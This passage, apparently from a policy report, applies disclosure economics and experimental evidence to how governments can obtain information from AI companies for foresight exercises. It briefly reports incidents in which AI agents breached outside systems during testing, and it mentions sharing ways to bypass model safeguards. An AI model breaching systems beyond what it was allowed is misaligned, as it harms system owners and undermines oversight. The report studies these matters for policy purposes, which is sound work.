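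Disclosure is clearly costly for AI companies, but treating the cost as fixed is unrealistic. Smith notes that critics often ask why it doesn't depend on the information the firm holds. Details of a dangerous ability could help an attacker, and an impressive result may show rivals what is achievable, so the most worrying findings may also cost the most to share. If the cost were one-fifth of the danger score, it would still average 10 points across all companies, but the cut-off would fall from 80 to about 71.

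### Doubt about what the company knows

Companies also withhold information when releasing it would not reduce their earnings. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, which affect the share price but not the earnings themselves. In his model, investors can't tell whether a silent manager has bad news or no news, and a manager with no news has no way to prove it.

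Return to the AI example with free disclosure, but suppose there is only a half chance that a company has measured its model's danger. The silent group now contains all the companies that have not measured it, whose average is 50, and the informed companies above the cut-off. The government's estimate for a silent company is the weighted average of the two:

*T* = [½ × 50 + ½ × (1 − *T*/100) × (*T* + 100)/2] ÷ [½ + ½ × (1 − *T*/100)]

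The solution is *T* = 100 × (2 − √2), or about 59. If a company that has measured a danger of 95 stays silent, the government estimates its danger at about 59. About 71 per cent of all companies stay silent, and about three in ten of them are hiding a result. The government's estimates are still right on average, but it can't tell which silent companies are hiding results.

Even slight doubt about whether companies have the information lets many informed companies withhold their results. If one company in ten lacked the information, informed companies above a cut-off of about 76 would stay silent. Doubt and disclosure costs reinforce each other. If each company had a 50% chance of lacking the information and disclosure carried a 10-point cost, the cut-off would drop to 48, and more than half of the informed companies would stay silent.

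Smith suggests using Dye's model for cases like drug trials, where outsiders don't know when a verifiable result will arrive, and the cost model for cases where managers clearly have the information. AI companies have both kinds of information. A company planning a training run knows how much computing power it will use, so if it won't give the figure, officials can infer that disclosure would harm it in some way. But officials often can't tell whether a company has tested an unreleased model for a particular dangerous ability, so a company that withholds its results can look the same as one that never ran the test.

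Tests that sometimes give no clear answer also make it possible to hide bad results. In an example from *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, a seller with a bad result stays silent, and the buyer cannot tell whether the result was bad or inconclusive. Inconclusive results are plausible in AI because a model's measured performance depends on elicitation, so a company can honestly doubt whether a low score means that the model lacks an ability.

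Officials would benefit from knowing which tests a company had run, even without the results. Milgrom's argument for full disclosure assumes that the recipient can verify a statement like "I have reported everything I know." He also considered a recipient who has time for only some of the data, and found that the seller then reports the most favourable items. Suppose a company has 40 independent test results, each equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100, with lower scores being better, and officials have time to read five. The five lowest would average about 7. Officials who knew there were 40 could infer that the other 35 were all worse, and would estimate an overall average near 50. If they thought the company had run only five tests, they would take 7 as the overall average.

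### Statements that officials cannot check

A company cannot prove what its research plans are or what it believes will come next. If it wants the lowest possible estimate of danger whatever the truth, as in the examples so far, its unverifiable statements are uninformative, because every such company would say whatever produced the lowest estimate.

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied the case in which the sender's and the recipient's interests partly overlap. For example, a company that expects to work with the same officials for years might want them to be roughly right but slightly too relaxed. Crawford and Sobel proved that such a sender can reveal only which of several ranges the truth lies in.

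In the standard example, the truth is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The sender has a bias of 0.1, so it wants the recipient's estimate to be 0.1 above the truth. Each side's loss is proportional to the square of the distance between the recipient's estimate and the estimate that side prefers. Suppose there are two messages, "low" for values below *x* and "high" for values above it. The recipient's estimates will be the midpoints of the two ranges, *x*/2 and (1 + *x*)/2. When the truth is exactly *x*, the sender must be indifferent between the messages, so its preferred estimate, *x* + 0.1, must be halfway between those midpoints. Solving *x* + 0.1 = (2*x* + 1)/4 gives *x* = 0.3.

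A third message would not be credible. Senders will be honest at every boundary only if each range is wider than the one below it by four times the bias, here 0.4. Even if the lowest range had no width, three ranges would need a total of 0 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, but the scale is only 1 long. With a bias of 0.25 or more, even two messages would not be credible, so senders could not convey any information.

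The pattern reverses for a company that wants to seem less dangerous. On the 0 to 100 scale, it reports "low" below 70 and "high" above, and officials estimate 35 when they hear "low" and 85 when they hear "high". The "high" range is much narrower, so an admission of danger is more informative than a reassurance. Even this crude exchange reduces the government's typical error (the root mean square) from about 29 points to about 18.

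The harm from biased talk also depends on how officials use it. In Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 9*, senders can distort a choice between fixed options but not an estimate that can take any value. Suppose officials want to restrict every model with a danger score above 50, while the company, with its 10-point bias, wants restrictions only above 60 and so admits to danger only above 60. Officials understand this, but a model reported as safe has an expected score of 30, so they leave it alone, and models between 50 and 60 go unrestricted. A foresight team that only has to choose a number is better placed because it can adjust for the bias and keep its estimates right on average.

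Governments can also compare what several companies tell them. Smith describes work by Marco Battaglini in which a recipient often gets the full truth from several biased senders by responding to conflicting reports in a way that leaves every sender worse off. Battaglini also found that this outcome is not robust. In AI, the result could apply only to things that several companies know, such as how quickly the field is moving. Rivals can't corroborate what one company has seen in its own unreleased model.

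Most real statements can't be fully proven, but making them has consequences. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* models this case, in which a sender can lie but is penalized for it. Grossman proposed another way to make an uncheckable claim credible, by backing it with a warranty on something that everyone can observe later. An AI company can't prove that its next model will stay below some level of danger, but it could agree to delay the release or pay a penalty if the model exceeds that level. A company that expected this to happen would find the promise expensive, so a refusal would itself be informative. But a company facing such a penalty has less reason to look hard for dangerous abilities.

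### Investors and regulators

The examples so far assume that a company wants to seem less dangerous. As the Government Office for Science noted, AI companies also want to seem capable so that they can attract investment. These two aims conflict when the same ability impresses investors and alarms regulators.

Frank Gigler modelled a similar conflict in 1994. In Smith's account, a firm has to raise money by selling shares while a competitor decides how much to produce. News of strong demand raises the share price but encourages the competitor to produce more. In private, the firm would always tell investors that demand was strong and tell the competitor that it was weak, so neither would learn anything. A public statement reaches both, so an exaggeration that helps the firm with one audience hurts it with the other. This allows the firm to say credibly which of several broad ranges demand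 falls into.

Suppose a company can win funding by publicly claiming that its model is highly capable. The funding is worth 30 points to a company with a strong model, which needs more computing power, and 10 points to a company with a weak one. If the claim also brings scrutiny that takes 20 points from either company, only the strong company makes it, so everyone can believe it. If scrutiny takes only 5 points, both companies make the claim, and it no longer distinguishes them. If scrutiny takes 40, neither makes it. A public claim is therefore informative only while the loss from scrutiny is between the two companies' gains from funding, and a shift in regulation or investor sentiment can change that.

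This is a reason to give more weight to what a company says in public than to what it tells officials in private, when nobody can check the claims. It doesn't apply in the same way to evidence that officials can check, because confidentiality makes that evidence less risky to share. The comparison with Gigler's model is also imperfect, since capability and danger are separate. A company can tell both audiences that its model is excellent at programming and useless for designing weapons, and neither claim would do it much harm with the other audience.

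A company with two audiences may also withhold facts that it could prove. Smith cites a 1990 model by Alfred Wagenhofer in which good news makes another party more likely to take an action that harms the firm. In some outcomes, the firm discloses only moderate results. An AI company in that position would withhold disappointing results to protect its funding and alarming ones to avoid restrictions. A foresight team would see only the moderate results and might mistake them for the whole range.

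According to Smith, a firm tends to disclose good news when the news would discourage rivals, for example by showing that the firm is well ahead, and to withhold it when rivals could also benefit from it. By that reasoning, an AI company has more reason to publish a high score than the method behind it. OpenAI's GPT-4 report, which withheld the training details, is consistent with this, though a single case can't confirm it.

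### Assumptions that fit AI poorly

The classic models assume that everyone knows how bad the worst case is. Buyers can see the size of the apple box, and in the running example the danger scale ends at 100. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, had to assume an upper limit on harm to guarantee that their model of voluntary disclosure had a solution. Nobody knows the upper limit for AI. A government could choose a maximum danger to assume for silent companies, but any company whose model was more dangerous than that would gain by staying silent.

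The government also has to know which way the company wants to mislead it. If officials suspect the company of hiding danger, they should assume the model's capabilities are high, but if they suspect it of exaggerating to investors, they should assume they are low. A company with both motives may stay silent about an unreleased model because the model is disappointing or because it is alarming. Officials who want to assume the worst then have to decide which of the two they are worried about.

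The assumption that the company cares what the recipient thinks fits foresight least well. A buyer's low opinion reduces the price at once, whereas a scenario team's opinion about 2030 may not affect a company for years. Suppose the team's estimate matters to the company only one-fifth as much as the rating in the original example. The harm from revealing the same trade secret would then equal a loss of 50 points on the team's scale instead of 10, and no company would disclose. Even a perfectly sceptical foresight team would learn nothing unless its conclusions affected something the company cared about, such as regulation, contracts or its relationship with the government.

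Other simplifications make the models too pessimistic. To test his argument under the harshest conditions, Grossman assumed that buyer and seller would never meet again. AI companies deal with the same few governments repeatedly, so they have reason to build a reputation for candour. Smith also notes that managers disclose bad news more often than the standard models can explain, perhaps to protect their reputations or avoid lawsuits. AI companies also have motives other than influencing the next official estimate.

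### Why a duty to report can discourage testing

Requiring companies to report what they know may not make them more informative, because a company can comply by avoiding knowledge it would have to report. Mulani and Whittlestone gave this worry as one reason for keeping their proposed scheme voluntary, and economists had already formalized it. In *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) concluded that "only if disclosure is mandatory will a seller not test and disclose."

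In the running example, suppose that disclosure is free again, but no company knows its model's danger until it runs a test, which costs 5 points. Under voluntary disclosure, a company that tests can publish a good result and hide a bad one. Even if the government put silent companies at 50, half of all tests would give a lower number, and publishing one of these would lower the government's estimate by 25 points on average. A test would therefore be worth 12.5 points, well above its cost, so every company tests. Unravelling then begins, and the government learns every company's result.

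Under compulsory reporting, a company that tests has to publish whatever it finds, so the estimate it receives from officials will average 50. A company that does not test also receives 50, because officials know it would have had to publish any result. A company loses 5 points by testing and gains nothing on average, so none of them test and the government learns nothing.

This outcome depends on strong assumptions. Officials must at least sometimes be able to tell an untested model from a concealed result, or companies would hide their findings. Testing must also have no value apart from its effect on the government's estimate. Polinsky and Shavell relaxed the second assumption. In their model, firms can set better prices once they know how risky their products are, so some still test under compulsory reporting, but fewer than under voluntary disclosure. AI companies also have other reasons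 to test, such as finding faults before customers do.

Polinsky and Shavell found that compulsory reporting can be better or worse for society than voluntary disclosure. It makes better use of the information firms already have, but voluntary disclosure leads them to collect more. The two systems give the same result when firms must pay for any harm they cause, even if they were careful, because consumers know they will be compensated and so don't need the information. This result is of little help to a government planning for AI, which needs the information to prepare and might never recover the cost of a disaster from the company responsible.

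Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, concluded that voluntary disclosure gives people too much incentive to gather information, and that mandatory disclosure is desirable for sellers, though buyers might need the freedom to stay silent. Bar-Gill and Porat (2020), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, found that mandatory disclosure works ideally when both sides know equally little before anyone investigates, but not when the owner knows more from the start. In that case, voluntary disclosure is sometimes more efficient. AI companies usually know more than the government before testing begins, so Shavell's conclusion about sellers may not apply to them.

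Heavier penalties for concealment will not necessarily increase disclosure. Dye (2017), in *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, models sellers who must pay damages to buyers if caught withholding an estimate of an asset's value. Sellers in the model disclose less often when the damages are larger or when buyers are more likely to catch them. One plausible reason is that buyers who expect compensation are less wary when a seller discloses nothing. A fine paid to the state might not have that effect, so the finding is weaker evidence against fines than against damages.

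A government can avoid the testing problem if it can require the tests as well as the results. Polinsky and Shavell agree that compulsory reporting would then be the better system, but they doubt that regulators know enough to specify all the right tests. American rules require bicycle manufacturers to test brakes for a rider weighing 150 pounds but not for a heavier one. Mattress makers have to test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes but not the toxicity of the smoke. AI regulators have a harder task because new models can gain abilities that nobody thought to test for when the rules were written.

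Letting the company choose the test can also limit what officials learn. In *Test Design* (2019), sellers choose both which test to run and whether to reveal the result, and simple pass-or-fail tests tend to dominate. A foresight team can learn from a pass that a model is below a threshold, but not how far below it is or how quickly successive models are approaching it. Pre-release access lets officials choose the test and see the score. The company then gains nothing by remaining ignorant about whatever they test.

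## Experiments on what people disclose and how silence is read

Unravelling works only if readers treat silence as bad news. Laboratory experiments can test whether they do, because the experimenter knows what each silent sender was hiding. Most of these experiments used students playing for small sums, but studies of films and food labels provide some evidence from real markets.

### The disclosure game

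Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, used a simple game with two players. The sender receives a whole number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and either shows it to the receiver or leaves a blank. The sender cannot lie. The receiver then guesses the number. Receivers earn more the closer they get, while senders earn more the higher the guess, whatever the truth:

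- sender's points = 110 − 20 × |5 − guess|^1.4
- receiver's points = 110 − 20 × |true number − guess|^1.4

The sender earns 110 points if the receiver guesses 5 and about 57 if the receiver guesses 3, but loses about 29 if the receiver guesses 1. If players reasoned as the theory assumes, senders would show every number from 2 upwards, and receivers would guess 1 whenever they saw a blank.

Instead, senders showed good numbers and hid bad ones, and many receivers guessed too high when the sender showed nothing. Jin and colleagues also asked the players what they expected others to do. Senders' expectations were accurate on average and closely matched how much they hid, which suggests they were mostly taking advantage of the receivers' mistakes.

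Sheth (2019), in *Disclosure of information under competition*, came close to replicating the study with 173 people, mostly undergraduates, at the University of Nottingham. Some played a version much like Jin and colleagues' game without feedback. It lasted 30 rounds, players were randomly re-paired each round to limit the effect of reputation, and nobody learned the results between rounds. In the other version, each receiver faced two senders at once and named a favourite, who then had a 75 per cent chance of being the one paid.

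| Number the sender held | How often a lone sender showed it | How often competing senders showed it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (best news) | 97% | 98% |
| 4 | 91% | 98% |
| 3 | 71% | 85% |
| 2 | 25% | 41% |
| 1 (worst news) | 7% | 9% |

Lone senders hid 42 per cent of their numbers, about twice as many as the theory allows. Their silence was still informative, since about four in five of the hidden numbers were 1s or 2s.

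### How receivers interpreted a blank

The numbers that lone senders hid averaged 1.85, while receivers' guesses averaged 2.29. A receiver who drew no conclusion from a blank would have guessed 3, the average of all five numbers. Sheth's receivers therefore made about three-fifths of the adjustment needed to match the hidden numbers' average.

An error of that size can stop unravelling well before full disclosure. In the earlier example of AI models with danger scores from 0 to 100 and free disclosure, suppose that officials start with an estimate of 50 and move it only three-fifths of the way towards the silent group's true average. Companies whose models score above a cut-off *T* then stay silent, where *T* = 50 + 0.6 × [(*T* + 100)/2 − 50], so *T* is about 71. Officials would estimate the silent group's average score at about 71, when it would actually be about 86.

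Receivers partly misjudged what senders would do. When Sheth asked how often they expected senders to show each number, their answers implied that hidden numbers averaged 1.99, slightly above the truth. Yet the same people's guesses averaged 2.29, so with one sender, most of the error seems to have come from failing to apply their own beliefs about senders. Jin and colleagues also found both kinds of mistake, according to their column on the economics site VoxEU.

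Officials could avoid the second mistake with some arithmetic. In one of Sheth's examples, a receiver expects senders to show 10 per cent of the 1s, 40 per cent of the 2s, 70 per cent of the 3s, 90 per cent of the 4s and 95 per cent of the 5s. If senders held 100 of each number, they would hide 90 ones, 60 twos, 30 threes, 10 fours and 5 fives, and the hidden numbers would average 1.87. A foresight team could do the same for a missing test result by estimating how often a company would publish each possible score. The answer would depend on those estimates, but the team would at least have to make them explicit.

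People also become more sceptical of silence with experience. Jin and colleagues found that many receivers were not sceptical enough without repeated feedback, and that telling them the true number afterwards effectively corrected this. Even without feedback, Sheth's receivers lowered their guesses after a blank by about half a point over the 30 rounds. Sheth also cites a 1989 auction experiment by Forsythe and colleagues, in which buyers eventually learned to assume the worst.

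There is weaker evidence for an easier remedy, telling receivers how often senders disclosed each number. In the VoxEU column, Jin and colleagues wrote that this improved receivers' guesses and led senders to disclose more, but they no longer found this benefit in a later version of the study.

### Competition, doubt and complexity

In Sheth's experiment, competition led senders to disclose more but didn't make receivers more sceptical. When only one of the two senders showed a number, receivers nearly always preferred that sender, which put silent senders at a disadvantage. Senders then hid fewer middling numbers, so the average hidden number fell to 1.62. Receivers still guessed 2.23 after a blank, so they overestimated silent senders' numbers by more than before. They earned more overall mainly because they had fewer blanks to interpret.

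A government that persuades most companies to disclose faces the same risk. It will know more about the industry but may judge the few companies that stay silent too generously. It also can't assume that competition will make companies more open with a foresight team. Sheth's senders were competing to be chosen, whereas an AI company that tells the team little doesn't usually lose business to a more candid rival. Contracts that depended on disclosure would create more competitive pressure to share information.

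*Disclosure of Verifiable Information under Competition*, an auction experiment by Penczynski, Koch and Zhang, also found that competition increased disclosure. Sellers often reported selectively, and buyers lowered their bids in response, but not by enough. According to Sheth, an earlier version of this work found that buyers were no better off under competition, so the benefit to readers is less certain than the increase in disclosure by senders.

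In these games, receivers know that a silent sender has a number to hide. Jansen and Pollak (2015), in *Strategic Disclosure of Demand Information by Duopolists*, removed that certainty. Each of two competing firms learned the state of demand only with some probability, so a silent firm might have had nothing to report. Theory predicts that informed firms will disclose selectively to influence their rival, and the players often did. The result held across different information structures, types of competition and degrees of product similarity. The recipient was a rival firm, not a regulator, but officials face a similar doubt when they don't know whether a company has run a particular test.

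Requiring senders to disclose information doesn't remove their incentive to obscure bad news. In *Complex Disclosure*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2022) required senders to report truthfully but let them choose how complicated to make the report. Senders chose complex reports more than half the time and benefited because receivers made mistakes. An AI company could do something similar by sending officials hundreds of pages of accurate test results, each obtained with different tools and settings. Expert staff would have a clear advantage over the experiment's student participants, but only if they had time to read the results.

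### Films that critics couldn't see

Film studios usually show new films to critics before release, but they sometimes withhold poor ones. In *To Review or Not to Review?*, Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2012) studied 1,303 widely released films and found that withholding a film from critics was associated with 10 to 30 per cent more revenue at the American box office. If audiences had fully understood why there were no reviews, withholding a film should have brought no premium.

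In a follow-up study, *Estimating Structural Models of Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchy Thinking in the Field* (2013), Brown, Camerer and Lovallo looked more closely at films from 2000 to 2009. When they matched the withheld films with reviewed ones that studios had been about as likely to withhold, the premium rose to between 35 and 55 per cent. Fans also rated the withheld films about half a point lower out of ten than reviewed films of comparable quality, as if they had expected something better. The premium was smaller in Mexico, where films usually opened after the American reviews were available.

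Brown and colleagues explained the premium with a model in which people follow only a few steps of the unravelling argument. Someone who takes no steps assumes that an unreviewed film is average, or 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. Someone who takes one step realises that studios would withhold everything below 50, and so expects 25. This model fitted the data better than one in which everyone followed the argument to the end.

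The evidence for a causal effect is weaker than in the laboratory because studios chose which films to withhold, and they may have chosen bad films that had unusually good trailers. However, studios should have profited from marketing such films heavily, and withheld films with large marketing budgets tended to earn less than the other factors predicted. Another weakness is that the premium wasn't statistically significant for 2000 to 2005, when the main analysis included only 43 withheld films.

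In that analysis, studios withheld 43 of 778 films in the earlier years and 93 of 525 from 2006 to 2009. Brown and colleagues suggest that studios gradually noticed that these films did well enough without reviews, while audiences were slower to learn what a lack of reviews meant. AI companies could similarly learn which omissions officials fail to question.

### Salad dressing and cooking oil

*The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices* (Mathios, 2000) compares supermarket sales before and after an American law made nutrition labels compulsory on most foods. Before the law, every low-fat salad dressing had a label, while most of the fattier ones did not. Shoppers could have inferred that an unlabelled dressing was not low in fat, but unlabelled dressings varied widely in fat content, and shoppers had no way to tell which were the fattiest. Once labels were compulsory, sales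 of the fattiest dressings fell significantly.

Shoppers could have correctly guessed the average fat content of unlabelled dressings and still underestimated the fattest, so the fall doesn't prove that they had been naive. Similarly, a sceptical government could correctly guess the average capability of the models that AI companies keep quiet about and still underestimate the most capable. This can be a serious loss for a foresight team, because an unusually capable model may matter more to its scenarios than the industry average.

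Voluntary labelling worked much better for cooking oil. *The Importance of Nutrition Labeling and Health Claim Regulation on Product Choice*, by Mathios, found that virtually every oil already had a nutrition label before the law required one, and producers were competing to advertise the healthier kinds of fat. The law then banned health claims for cooking oils because all of them are high in total fat. In 20 stores of a New York supermarket chain, shoppers moved towards oils with more saturated and less monounsaturated fat, generally a less healthy combination. The oils still carried labels, so producers' explanations of what the figures meant for health had probably influenced shoppers in ways the figures alone did not. A government that replaces voluntary explanations with a fixed form could similarly lose information that the form doesn't convey.

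### What carries over to a ministry

No published experiment seems to have put officials, expert advisers or AI developers in the roles of sender and receiver, so applying the laboratory results to a ministry means extrapolating from students. Officials would plausibly also be too trusting of silence, since students in several experiments were and film audiences seem to have been. It is much harder to guess how large the officials' error would be.

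Repeated dealings should help officials interpret a company's silence. Sheth's receivers were matched with senders at random, while a ministry may deal with the same few companies for years and remember which of them misled it. But the feedback that made students more sceptical came quickly and gave the exact answer. Officials may not learn what a company withheld until it releases the model, possibly a year later, and they may never find out about a model it keeps for internal use.

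Expert staff clearly help when a report is technical, but they may be no better than other readers at interpreting silence. Among Sheth's receivers, scores on three reasoning questions did not significantly predict guesses after a blank. However, there were only 69 receivers, and a short reasoning test is a poor measure of AI expertise. Experts might still do better, partly because they would know which results a company should have by a given stage of development.

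Because there are only a few companies, officials will find it difficult to estimate how often companies disclose each kind of result. But they can practically question every company directly, which the receivers in these games could not do. They can ask whether a company has run a test, which settings it used and why it won't share the result. A refusal to answer a specific question is better evidence than a gap in a published report, although the company may still have an innocent reason.

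Higher stakes could make withholding information more or less effective than it was in the laboratory. Sheth's players earned about £12 on average, while an AI company might be protecting a major product release. The company would plan its disclosures more carefully than a student would, but officials would have more reason to scrutinise them. Unlike the laboratory sender, the company may also be silent to protect a trade secret, so officials who always assumed the worst would sometimes overestimate the danger.

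Officials also have to notice that something is missing. The students saw a blank where a number should have been, but Brown and colleagues thought that many film-goers didn't know whether critics had seen a film in advance. Horizon scans have the same problem, because a company's publications don't show which tests it left out. If a ministry asked every developer the same questions, it would at least see which ones went unanswered. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, which builds on Jin and colleagues' game, suggests that receivers may also find it easier to work out why some attributes are blank when they see a sender's choices about several at once.

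## Reasons companies and researchers give for sharing or withholding

AI companies and their staff have several motives at once, unlike senders in laboratory games, whose motives are set by the experimenter. Most of the evidence about these motives comes from interviews, policy documents and public letters. These sources help researchers list the reasons but not rank them. A company that hid an alarming test result would probably cite trade secrets, because that sounds better than fear of regulation. A company hoping for a government contract can truthfully say that it also cares about safety.

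Nobody seems to have published a survey of frontier developers on why they share or withhold information in foresight exercises. The closest evidence comes from firms that sell AI to local governments, from researchers who have worked with frontier developers, and from the developers' industry body.

### Firms that sell AI to public bodies

The GovAI Coalition, a group of American state and local governments and other public bodies, asks AI vendors to fill in a FactSheet with 23 open-ended questions on topics such as a product's design, training data and performance. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examines what vendors disclose and why. The researchers interviewed nine people from vendors and ten public officials for 60 to 90 minutes each, and scored 39 completed FactSheets on a three-point scale.

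Vendors were most forthcoming about what their products were for. Sixteen of the 39 FactSheets received the top score for describing intended uses and limits, while 22 received the lowest score for describing training data. One vendor wrote only that it had collected its data with "proprietary methods". Twenty-one FactSheets contained no performance results, and 18 of those named a performance measure without giving a figure.

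The interviews suggest that many vendors treated the form as an advertisement, since the coalition keeps a searchable public registry where potential customers may first come across a product. One vendor wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its FactSheet. In response to questions about performance, several vendors reported business benefits such as staff time saved and rarely included tests that might have revealed faults.

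Vendors also feared that their answers would reach competitors. Freedom-of-information laws let outsiders request government records. One interviewee, who runs a one-person company, complained that "everything's FOIAed" and that written answers could go straight to a competitor, but also said that firms that share more with state and local governments get better opportunities. Publicity helps sell a product, but details of how it works could help a rival copy it. A product executive at a larger vendor was unwilling to disclose the company's methods because "that's our edge."

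Nine interviews are too few to establish how common these views are. Kuehnert and colleagues also recruited participants partly through the coalition, so the vendors may have been more open than most. Vendors may also fear disclosure more than the legal risk warrants. American federal law exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information from release, and many states have similar exemptions, but a small firm without lawyers may not want to rely on them.

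Frontier developers are in a different position from these vendors, none of which had more than 200 staff. Many of the vendors had built their products on models such as GPT-4, so they couldn't describe training data that the model's developer had never shown them. Frontier developers have that information, and their lawyers can negotiate confidentiality terms before they share it. But vendors fill in the form to win a customer, and developers don't have that incentive to answer a scenario team, which isn't buying anything.

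The worry about written records probably applies to frontier developers too, because their methods are worth far more to rivals. Trust probably matters for them as well. One official told Kuehnert and colleagues that a vendor had answered as well as it could because it "felt safe in the relationship" and knew that the questions weren't a trap.

### Frontier developers' reasons for withholding

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists four obstacles to reporting by developers. Rivals could exploit commercially sensitive information, reports of incidents could damage a company's reputation, and lawyers could use those reports against it in court. Companies may also hold back unless they know their competitors will take the same risks. Three of the paper's ten authors did the work at Google DeepMind, so the list reflects some inside knowledge,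 but it is not based on a survey of developers.

In May 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members were Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, published *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*. The paper adds two reasons for withholding information: legal ambiguity about what companies may share, and fear of penalties from regulators. The Forum presents these as general principles and gives no example of a company that withheld information because of them. Its members would have to comply with any new reporting rules, so they have an interest in arguing that broad rules would backfire.

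Many of these reasons concern rivals or the public. Whether they also justify withholding information from a government depends on how officials handle it.

| Reason to withhold | Would confidential sharing with a government remove it? |
|---|---|
| Trade secrets | Largely, if officials keep the information from rivals |
| Leaks | No, since every additional recipient adds some risk |
| Freedom-of-information requests | Only if an exemption clearly covers the material |
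| Reputation | Partly, since the public would not see the report but officials would |
| Liability | Not by itself, since a report could still show what the company knew |
| Competition law | Mostly, if officials do not pass one company's plans to another |
| Fear of restrictions | No, since the government could impose them |

Kolt and colleagues proposed protecting trade secrets by giving different recipients different information. Only governments would receive details of a model's development and use, such as its architecture, computing power and upcoming training runs. Governments, other developers and independent experts would all receive information about risks and safeguards. For example, a company would tell its rivals about a dangerous use of its model, but not how it had trained the model.

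This arrangement suits foresight because a scenario team most needs the material that the plan reserves for governments. But the boundary is hard to draw because, as Kolt and colleagues acknowledge, a technique for making a model behave as intended can be both a safeguard and an advance in capability. They would also let companies report some incidents to rivals anonymously, to protect the companies' reputations, but would show the names to trusted officials.

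Confidentiality doesn't help when a company worries about what the government itself will do. The Frontier Model Forum warns that if taking part in a sharing scheme can trigger a reporting duty, companies "will rationally limit what they share." Recent events make that worry plausible. In June 2026, the American administration placed restrictions on Anthropic. That September, AI companies disclosed new incidents in which AI agents had breached outside systems during testing, and Florida sought to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report both September events in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, but do not say that the disclosures prompted Florida's action.

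*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by December, members of Congress had proposed three bills that would let the government block dangerous models. A company that opposes such laws has a reason to withhold new evidence that their supporters could use. A government could partly reassure companies by forbidding its foresight team to pass their information to regulators. But if the team then learned of an urgent danger, it would have to break that rule or withhold the information from officials who could act on it.

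### What the Frontier Model Forum's members share

In March 2025, the Forum's member companies signed a voluntary agreement to share three kinds of information:

- vulnerabilities, such as ways to bypass a model's safeguards;
- threats, such as people trying to steal or tamper with a model;
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks or a model's ability to act autonomously.

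The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page describes its mandate as creating a trusted channel between industry, civil society and government. More than a year after the agreement, companies were still sharing information only with one another, and the Forum was exploring how to include governments. The Forum says the first year led to concrete safety and security improvements at member companies, but its May 2026 brief doesn't describe them.

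Even if the Forum extended the agreement to governments on the same terms, officials would receive only part of what they need for foresight. The agreement's third category covers some of the most worrying capabilities, but the agreement does not cover training dates, computing power, research plans or harmless but economically important abilities, such as doing most accounting work.

The agreement may also make it harder for companies to pass on what they learn from one another. Recipients can use shared information only for nine safety and security purposes, such as testing models, improving safeguards and responding to incidents. Helping a government plan for 2030 is not clearly among them. An employee who learned about a rival's dangerous capability through the Forum might therefore need new permission before mentioning it at a government workshop. Meanwhile, the agreement gives its members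 a better view of the industry's risks than officials have.

### Competition law

Competition (antitrust) law limits what rivals can agree to, and an exchange of business plans can become evidence of an illegal agreement. The Frontier Model Forum designed its sharing arrangements partly to comply with this law.

On 18 September 2026, four paying users of AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in federal court in California. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development and that this would make subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent other subscribers nationwide. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the case rests largely on public statements. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together,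 and leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed the same day.

Amodei had anticipated the legal problem in his essay, which asked the American government to mediate discussions between developers or at least to permit them by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations." OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed the idea of consistent federal safety requirements but replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or new legislation to start work. Altman may have meant steps that OpenAI could take alone, which would be compatible with Amodei's position. If he meant joint work with rivals, the two chief executives disagree about how much the law restricts such work, and outsiders would have reason to be cautious when a company cites the law to explain its silence.

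The plaintiffs object to rivals acting together. Fortune reports that they do not object to companies asking Congress, the White House or a government agency for regulation, or even for an antitrust exemption. They also accept that a company may decide on its own to slow down for safety, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026).

In Belfield's view, sharing sensitive plans with a government alone should not raise competition concerns. Those concerns do arise if officials invite several companies to a workshop to discuss release plans, or repeat one company's plans to another. Officials could avoid this by holding private briefings on training plans and limiting workshops to published evidence and broad trends.

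### Why companies share anyway

Companies that give information to governments can influence the rules they will later have to follow. The Frontier Model Forum wants reportable incidents to be defined with help from the companies that would have to report them. The chance to influence rules may lead a company to share more but give a less balanced account, because it has most to gain from sharing facts that support the rules it prefers.

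The vendors' interviews show how the hope of a sale can encourage disclosure, but a contract, once won, can discourage it. Pozniak and Sania argue in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (2026) that developers face commercial and contractual pressure to keep quiet about failures in classified settings. A company could therefore be open with the department that buys its model but tell a foresight team elsewhere in government very little.

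Companies can also get useful help in return for sharing information. Kolt and colleagues write that government national security specialists could respond to a report about a model's cyber or biological capabilities by suggesting further tests. Their plan would also reward reporting by giving other participants' safety information only to developers that contribute reports.

Governments have mostly not yet promised legal protection to companies that share information. Kolt and colleagues suggest "safe harbours", legal provisions that would shield companies from liability arising from their reports, as some environmental and financial laws already do. To encourage companies to keep a voluntary promise, they also suggest a deposit that each company would recover gradually by taking part in good faith. The deposit would make refusing to share costly, which fits economic models where companies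 disclose only when withholding information would leave them worse off.

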